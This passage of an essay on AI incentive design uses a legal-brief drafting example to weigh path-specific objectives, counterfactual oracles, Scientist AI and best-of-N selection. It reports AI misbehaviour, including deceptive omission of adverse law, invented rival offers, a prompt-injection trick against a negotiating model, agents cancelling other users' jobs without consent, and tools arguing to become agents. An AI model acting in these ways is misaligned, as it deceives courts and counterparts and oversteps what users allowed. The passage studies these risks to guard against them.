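Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this. The developer marks some variables as delicate, meaning that their proper values are hard to specify and manipulating them can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. The developer also picks a default action. The system then scores each possible action as though the delicate variables had the values they would have had after the default action. Effects that don't pass through the delicate variables count as usual.

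Suppose the company's default is a plain draft with a 0.50 chance of success. Draft 1 explains the law better, which adds 0.10 through the merits. Draft 2 adds 0.04 through the merits and another 0.12 through the judge's bias, because it mentions the company's donations.

| Draft | Gain through the merits | Gain through the judge's bias | Chance of winning | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
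| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Draft 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Draft 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

A system that maximises the chance of winning picks Draft 2. A system with the path-specific objective picks Draft 1, which is six percentage points less likely to win. Both systems may have information about the judge's bias, but using it improves only the first system's score on its objective.

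Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way round, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. The objective prevents the agent from changing the delicate variable for gain but lets it take advantage of the variable's current value. A drafting system built this way wouldn't try to increase a judge's goodwill, but it could still choose legal arguments that work especially well on a judge who already likes the company.

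Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if a delicate variable is what they call stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

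The choice of default also matters. Suppose the first of the two firms treats its rival's output as delicate. If its default is to make 40, it expects the rival to make 40 and makes 40 itself. If its default is to make nothing, it acts as though the rival were making 60 and makes only 30. The rival actually makes 45, so the firm earns 1,350 instead of 1,600.

The problem is worse in trading. Farquhar and colleagues give the market price of an asset as an example of a delicate variable, because deliberately moving it may be illegal. But a trader who ignores how their orders affect the price also ignores the reason to keep those orders small. In Kyle's model, such a trader would buy without limit whenever a share looked underpriced, so a fund would need a separate cap on its orders.

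For a brief, someone must know the diagram well enough to divide an effect between its routes. That may be impossible if the routes overlap. Suppose a strong legal argument also makes the judge think better of the company. The judge's view of the merits then affects the ruling both directly and through goodwill. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem implying that, in general, no experiment can separate these two effects, however many judges take part. Nobody could calculate the 0.04 and 0.12 for Draft 2 from a record of past rulings alone. The developer would have to rely on a simulated judge or on further assumptions.

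Before training begins, the developer must also decide which routes are legitimate. The causal diagram doesn't show which ones are, so this is an ethical and legal judgement. Few lawyers would defend an appeal to a judge's taste for charity, but a vivid account of how the dismissal happened may both clarify the facts and arouse sympathy. A judge may also trust a brief because its author has been honest in the past, which is a reason for belief unrelated to the brief's argument.

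Even with a perfect division, the permitted route still works by changing what the judge believes. If a draft leaves out a binding decision that favours the worker, the judge will think the company's legal position is stronger than it is. The draft gains from this through the judge's view of the merits, which is the permitted route, so the path-specific objective rewards the deception just as it would reward a better explanation.

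A developer could split the judge's view of the merits into correct and mistaken beliefs and count only the correct ones. That would require a checker who knows what the law and the record support, and such a checker could grade the brief directly against a rubric. The path-specific score would still help, because it would reward explanations that this particular judge is likely to understand. It would probably work best alongside a rule of candour. The developer could then use the rubric to catch false or incomplete statements and the path-specific score to choose between honest drafts.

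### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong, who had objected that Karnofsky's tool might choose its summaries for their effect on people, later proposed a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system whose score never depends on what it says in an answer people read. A random device hides some of the answers from everyone, perhaps one in a hundred. An automatic process later scores each hidden answer by comparing it with what happened. The system gets a fixed score for any answer that people read. It can therefore raise its score only by accurately predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

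This removes any incentive to make a forecast come true by publishing it. The drawback is that the forecasts describe what would happen if they were not published. In the court example, the oracle would predict that judges will grant 70% of strong motions, but the true figure would be 74% once people had read the forecast. The error is harmless if few people act on the forecast, and more serious if many do.

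A developer can't apply the method directly to a text meant to persuade its reader. If the random device hides a brief, the judge never reads it, so there is no ruling on that brief to score. If the developer shows the judge the hidden brief to get a score, the system is again rewarded for its effect on the judge.

The developer can still ask questions whose answers nobody needs to read, such as what a particular lawyer would write for this client. When the device hides the system's answer, the lawyer writes a brief without seeing it, and the score measures how closely the answer matches the brief. This gives the system an output-directed objective, but it is the familiar one of resembling a good brief, so the system would have no reason to write anything better than the lawyer would.

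### Training that ignores consequences

Armstrong's oracle is scored on an answer only when nobody sees it. Bengio and colleagues exclude the effects of answers from training altogether. Their design, Scientist AI, is centred on a Predictor that receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts, while nearly everything else is recorded as something a particular person said. A legal brief would be recorded as claims that a particular lawyer made to a particular court. The Predictor should then learn what lawyers tend to say and how reliable their claims are, rather than how to argue like them. This is meant to address the worry that a model trained on briefs will copy lawyers' aim of influencing readers.

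Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give from a fixed set of data. In consequence-invariant training, the effects of using the Predictor's answers never influence which Predictor the developers end up with. Developers may not reward it for those effects, whether real or predicted, or choose between saved versions based on which had better results in use. For example, a law firm couldn't keep one version because its clients won more cases when the firm used it.

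Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. If two futures that the evidence makes equally likely are swapped throughout the description of the world, consequence-invariant training must treat the swapped Predictors exactly as it treated the originals, so a training process that preferred one of the futures would fail. The protection depends on which swaps are possible. In their example, forecasts affect a number that moves up or down at random. A Predictor that satisfies the condition can't pull the number towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would pull it towards −5. It could still pull the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

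The central safety result puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages and, to cause serious harm, would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They say the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards the harmful pattern.

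The formula follows easily from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. Tests could reveal that dangerous Predictors are common but couldn't prove they are rare. The paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. It also leaves open how the ban on rewarding consequences relates to the mathematical condition, which is hard to check from a system's answers. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, deliberately skewed data or several Predictors working together.

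The Predictor would answer the question "Would this judge grant the motion if this draft were filed?" Consequence-invariant training restricts how developers choose the Predictor but lets it make predictions about any subject. The Predictor treats the filing as an intervention and returns the probability that the judge would then grant the motion. With good enough data, it would give about 0.60 for Draft 1 and 0.66 for Draft 2, even though Draft 2's higher figure comes from the judge's bias. Its training gave it no incentive to exaggerate either figure, because it was never rewarded for a motion succeeding.

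For the service that publishes forecasts, the surrounding program would look for a number that matches the Predictor's estimate once publication is taken into account, which is the stable forecast of 75%. If several numbers qualify, the program must choose between them by explicit, auditable rules. Bengio and colleagues do allow developers to include later events, such as the rulings that followed a forecast, in the data for a new training run. Over many runs, the Predictor's past influence could therefore still shape what it learns, although it should be able to attribute some of the change to its own forecasts.

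An honest Predictor can still help someone else influence other actors. A firm that asks how much its rival would produce if the firm itself produced 40 or 60 units gets the answers 40 and 30, which is enough to earn the extra 200. A program that queries the Predictor about a thousand drafts and files the one with the highest probability of winning is pursuing a win, whatever the Predictor's own training rewarded. Bengio and colleagues say that the combined system may be an agent even though the Predictor isn't, and they leave the safety of agents built around it to future work.

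The design includes a guardrail: the developer names a harmful event, and the surrounding program withholds an output if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of that event too much. A law firm could name the judge being misled about binding law as that event. This might stop many deceptive drafts, but the safety theorem would offer little reassurance about any one of them, because it concerns harms that need many coordinated errors, and one wrong estimate could let a misleading brief through.

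Searching through many drafts also makes small errors matter more. Suppose a thousand drafts are equally good and the Predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will then be about 16 points too high on average. Exact Bayesian probabilities would allow for this, but a real Predictor only approximates them. A program that always files the top-scoring draft will therefore tend to select drafts the Predictor has overrated, even if the Predictor does not have the goal of misleading anyone.

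## Separating the drafting from the choice of strategy

A program that files whichever draft an honest predictor rates highest still optimizes for winning, so it matters who or what chooses the draft. One proposal is for the AI system to supply drafts and forecasts while a person, or a program simple enough to check line by line, makes the choice. Karnofsky's tool and Bengio and colleagues' Predictor, which has a separate surrounding program, both work this way. In competitive work, though, the person choosing has an opponent who may choose faster or let an AI system choose.

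### A freight broker that prices by formula

Freight brokers hire carriers to move other firms' goods, and a large broker negotiates thousands of rates a day. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, describe a system in which a formula sets every price. A language model, if the broker uses one, only puts the offers into words. For each load, a separate pricing model supplies a floor F, a target G and a ceiling. In round t of ten, the broker offers

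F + (t/10)^(g/3) · (G − F),

where g is the percentage by which the target exceeds the floor. If the floor is $2,000 and the target is $2,060, g is 3 and the offer rises in equal steps, reaching $2,030 in round five. With a target of $2,020, there is little to gain by holding out, and the offer in round five is already $2,016. With a target of $2,300, it is only $2,009.

The pricing model may revise the target during a negotiation. A plain formula could then produce a lower offer than the last one, which carriers take as bad faith. To prevent this, the system finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If the last offer is already above the new target, the system repeats it.

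The pricing rule is output-directed because a checker can recalculate every offer without knowing anything about the carrier. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rule with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model that chose its own prices, in negotiations with five types of scripted carrier. Savings are the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the broker kept.

| Who sets the price | Deals reached | Savings per completed deal | Savings if failed deals count as zero |
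|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 64.4% | 0.690 | 0.444 |
| Language model | 69.6% | 0.642 | 0.447 |

The language model's extra deals could be worth more than the last column shows, where the two look equal, because a broker who fails to find a carrier may lose a customer. Nearly all of the model's advantage came from stubborn carriers, which barely moved from their opening price. It reached a deal with 32.9% of them, compared with the formula's 4.4%. The formula makes the same offers however the carrier behaves, and this hurts it most with stubborn carriers. The language model also withdrew offers an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, though its instructions didn't forbid this.

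When language models played the carriers, the formula reached a deal 75.8% of the time, with savings of 0.707. The broker sent template messages in that test, so the test doesn't show how a language model's wording would affect the results. All the loads were synthetic, and a stronger model might have beaten the formula.

The separation makes some attacks harder. The pricing formula doesn't take the carrier's messages as input, so a trick like "Inject+Voss" can't make it offer more than the target. But the formula doesn't control what the language model writes around the price. The model could still invent a cheaper rival carrier, so the broker would still have to check its claims.

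### Choosing the best of sixteen drafts

A brief can't be reduced to a number, so a law firm that separates drafting from choosing needs several drafts to choose from. Suppose a system trained only to imitate good briefs writes 16 drafts for the warehouse company, and their chances of winning are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best draft has about a 0.59 chance of winning. Choosing that draft adds about nine percentage points, even though the drafting system was never rewarded for winning.

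Selection is therefore a form of optimisation, and it makes the combined system world-directed. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a debating system in which one component generates candidate sentences and another picks the most persuasive, which it must keep word for word. The picker's instructions rank types of statement by persuasiveness, with plain claims at the top and concessions and retractions at the bottom. If the drafting component produced a sentence admitting a mistake, the picker would often discard it.

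This kind of search is easier to supervise than training on outcomes. The firm can keep all 16 drafts and their scores, so a supervisor can check whether the chosen draft is the only one that leaves out an adverse case. The number of drafts also limits what the search can find. If the drafter uses a misleading trick once in every thousand drafts, the trick will rarely appear among the 16.

| Drafts | Average chance of winning with the best draft | Chance that at least one draft contains the trick |
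|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.59 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 63% |

Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 adds only seven percentage points to the chance of winning, but makes the trick about 40 times as likely to appear. A firm can therefore get most of the benefit with little of the risk by choosing from a small batch. A small batch can still do harm if the fault is common. Hackenburg and colleagues chose from as few as 12 replies at a time, and this made their political conversations less accurate.

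These figures assume that whoever chooses knows each draft's true chance of winning. A chooser who identifies the better of two drafts only 57% of the time, the accuracy of Meta's reward model for advertisements, would gain about two points rather than nine from 16 drafts. Lawyers may do better, but nobody has measured how well they rank drafts for a particular judge.

If a lawyer chooses the strategy, the person trying to win owes the court a duty of candour and can lose their licence for breaching it. This is safer than using a system trained on outcomes, as long as the lawyer actually makes the choice.

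### A drafter that learns to please the chooser

A developer will be tempted to train the drafter on the lawyer's choices, because they are useful data. Training would then reward the drafter for pleasing the lawyer, as it would a system scored on a senior litigator's approval. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined a system that keeps revising its list of plans to allow for how people will react to the list. The only stable list might contain a single plan, too attractive for anyone to turn down.

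Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that the developer remove this incentive by scoring advice on the result it would produce if the client followed it, regardless of how likely the client is to follow it. Suppose that if the lawyer dislikes the system's draft, they will file a plain one with a 0.50 chance of winning.

| Draft | Chance of winning if filed | Chance the lawyer files it | Overall chance of winning |
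|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious in tone | 0.60 | 30% | 0.530 |
| Confident in tone | 0.55 | 90% | 0.545 |

A system scored on the overall chance offers the confident draft, or exaggerates the merits of the cautious one until the lawyer accepts it. With Drexler's score, it offers the cautious draft and gains nothing by exaggerating. The developer has to estimate the second column carefully, because if lawyers file aggressive drafts only in strong cases, the record will make aggressive drafts look better than they are.

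Drexler's score protects the client but not the counterpart. The chance of winning if the draft is filed still depends on how the judge reacts, so the system gains from a draft that misleads the judge. This solution works better for engineering than for litigation because the success of a bridge design doesn't depend on a judge's reaction.

Clients often undo the benefit of good advice, which gives developers a reason to make the advice more persuasive. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each chip worth a different amount to each player. The same model served as an adviser that recommended a move, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that moved without asking. Players could always decline its help.

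Earlier groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. Players changed 29.4% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. They revised their own offers only 30.5% of the time after the coach commented. Yet 44% of players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, while only 19% would choose the delegate.

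The delegate's advantage is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons. The result would also put these groups above the 59.5% that the agents achieved in simulation without people, which suggests that luck contributed. Players had only 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the model, so people with more time might make better use of an adviser. Even so, a developer could conclude from these results that the adviser needs to be more convincing, and the easiest way to make it so would be to train it on whether people accept its advice.

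### Keeping the examples that won

A developer can also let outcomes in through the training data. Suppose a law firm trains its drafter only by imitation, but each year discards the briefs that lost and retrains on those that won. At first, 10% of the drafter's briefs gloss over adverse cases. These win 60% of the time and candid briefs win 50%, so after one round the share of evasive briefs among the winners is

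(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 11.8%.

Each further round of training multiplies the odds of an evasive brief by 1.2. If the win rates stay the same, about half of all briefs are evasive after 12 rounds, and 81% are after 20. No part of the system predicts a judge's reaction, and every round looks like ordinary imitation.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain the connection mathematically. Let μ(x) be the old model's probability of writing brief x, π(x) the new model's probability, and R(x) the chance that x wins. Since any positive number u is at least 1 + log u, the new model's win rate satisfies

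Σ π(x)R(x) ≥ Σ μ(x)R(x) · [1 + log(π(x)/μ(x))].

The only part of the right-hand side that depends on the new model is the sum of μ(x)R(x) log π(x), so training the new model to imitate past winners maximises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when the new model is the same as the old one, so retraining that raises the right-hand side above its starting value also raises the win rate. The developer is in effect doing a cautious form of reinforcement learning.

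Training only on successful briefs is cautious because the model learns from nothing but briefs that the previous model wrote. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that dropping the failures keeps a model close to its previous behaviour and limits its progress until it generates new examples. But this limit applies to a single round, and a firm that retrains every year starts each round from the previous year's model, so the changes can add up. El and Zou used one round of this kind, called rejection fine-tuning, on sales pitches, and misrepresentation rose in both of the models they trained.

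Developers can do the same thing with whole models by testing several and keeping the one whose clients win most. Choosing one model out of eight provides much less information than rewarding every brief, so a single choice can't teach elaborate tactics, but it can still favour the model that happens to be the most evasive. To avoid both problems, the firm could have reviewers select examples and models by a rubric, without telling them which cases won.

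How much harm this selection can do also depends on which parts of the system the outcomes can change. Nguyen and colleagues suggest learning one constant in their pricing formula, which they set at 3, from past negotiations. Raising it from 1 to 6 increased the share of deals reached from 57.5% to 67.3% and lowered savings per deal from 0.775 to 0.642. Training this constant on outcomes would change only how quickly the system concedes. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers and could learn much more than that from the same record.

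### Pressure from rivals

A firm that takes all these precautions may have competitors that don't. Gwern argues that people who let AI systems act will beat people who use them only for advice, and cites advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. Gwern says that from about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

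Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can choose only to give advice, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also leaves out the penalties a court may impose on the client for the agent's misconduct.

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argued that a tool looking for the best plan will consider all of its users' resources, including itself, one of the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. Competition makes this plan more plausible. If a rival's system answers every motion within an hour, a tool could correctly advise a law firm to let it do the same.

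A commenter replied that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop would have no reason to do this. Armstrong answered that the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't prevent the tool from suggesting a plan in which it becomes an agent. Armstrong's argument is strongest for systems that can propose any plan. The freight formula can return only a price, and a system that drafts a brief for a given motion has little room to propose becoming an agent.

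Drexler proposes a set of bounded services as an alternative to a general agent, each with a narrow task and none with goals for the world at large. He argues that a firm can leave strategic choices to people without falling behind, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The 16 drafts support this argument. The best three have average chances of about 0.59, 0.56 and 0.55, so a lawyer who prefers the third for reasons not included in the forecast, such as the client's privacy, gives up only about four percentage points.

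Chess is different because a player makes dozens of choices in a game, one mistake can lose it, and only the result matters. Litigation involves fewer decisive choices, and a forecast of the ruling leaves out more of what matters. Gwern's example therefore applies better to trading than to litigation, at least while lawyers can still recognise a good brief.

Drexler accepts that competition can corrupt advice. If developers compete for customers, the most appealing systems may become more popular than the most useful ones. Even if a careful developer avoids selecting systems for winning, clients can do so by moving to whichever firm wins most often. If the worker's lawyer also files the best of 16 drafts, much of the company's nine-point gain probably disappears, just as rival advertisers' gains in persuasion tend to cancel out. But a firm that keeps to one draft while its opponents choose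 from 16 will lose cases it could have won.

### How quickly someone must choose

Suppose the court gives the warehouse company three weeks to answer a motion. A lawyer who spends a day choosing among drafts uses less than 5% of that time, and filing earlier has no benefit. In trading, a person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a price change, but a program that acts in a millisecond could place 250 orders in that time.

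Gwern makes the same point with Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If human review takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed this way. In litigation, the court's timetable sets the pace, so the limit hardly matters.

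Drexler expects AI to directly control fast tactical work such as financial trading and missile guidance. He points out that people can still choose the strategy, because a strategy chosen slowly can include very fast responses. The United States, for example, spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that provides for immediate retaliation. Similarly, a fund's managers can set a target holding, a maximum order size and the conditions for stopping, and leave the timing to a program. The freight formula is also this kind of strategy, because people decide on it in advance and it then sets thousands of prices.

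Rules set in advance can fail in unforeseen conditions. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software ran up huge losses in 2012 before staff could stop it. A program that halts trading after a fixed loss reacts faster than a person and is simple enough to check.

### One agent for each user

A person's good choice for one client doesn't ensure a good result for everyone involved. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each user. The users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible result.

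| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, able to exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where users shared a food order or a booking, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

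Much of the loss came from poor coordination. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With the food orders and bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often committed before the message arrived. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher for the group, so a developer who selected agents by group results could end up favouring such interference.

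More capable agents won't necessarily solve the problem. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that decide independently whether to use a limited resource. More sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more than less sophisticated ones did when it was scarce, but hardly overloaded it when it was plentiful.

The company and the dismissed worker can't resolve their dispute by sharing an agent, because they want opposite rulings, but they can still share rules. Paliskara and colleagues tested a check that stopped an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages, without changing any agent's goals or training. When they repeated runs in which Opus 5 had failed to honour the request, 73.1% succeeded with the check and 45.5% without it. Similarly, a court can require both sides to disclose adverse law, and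 an exchange can refuse orders above a certain size, whether a person, a formula or an outcome-trained system chose them.
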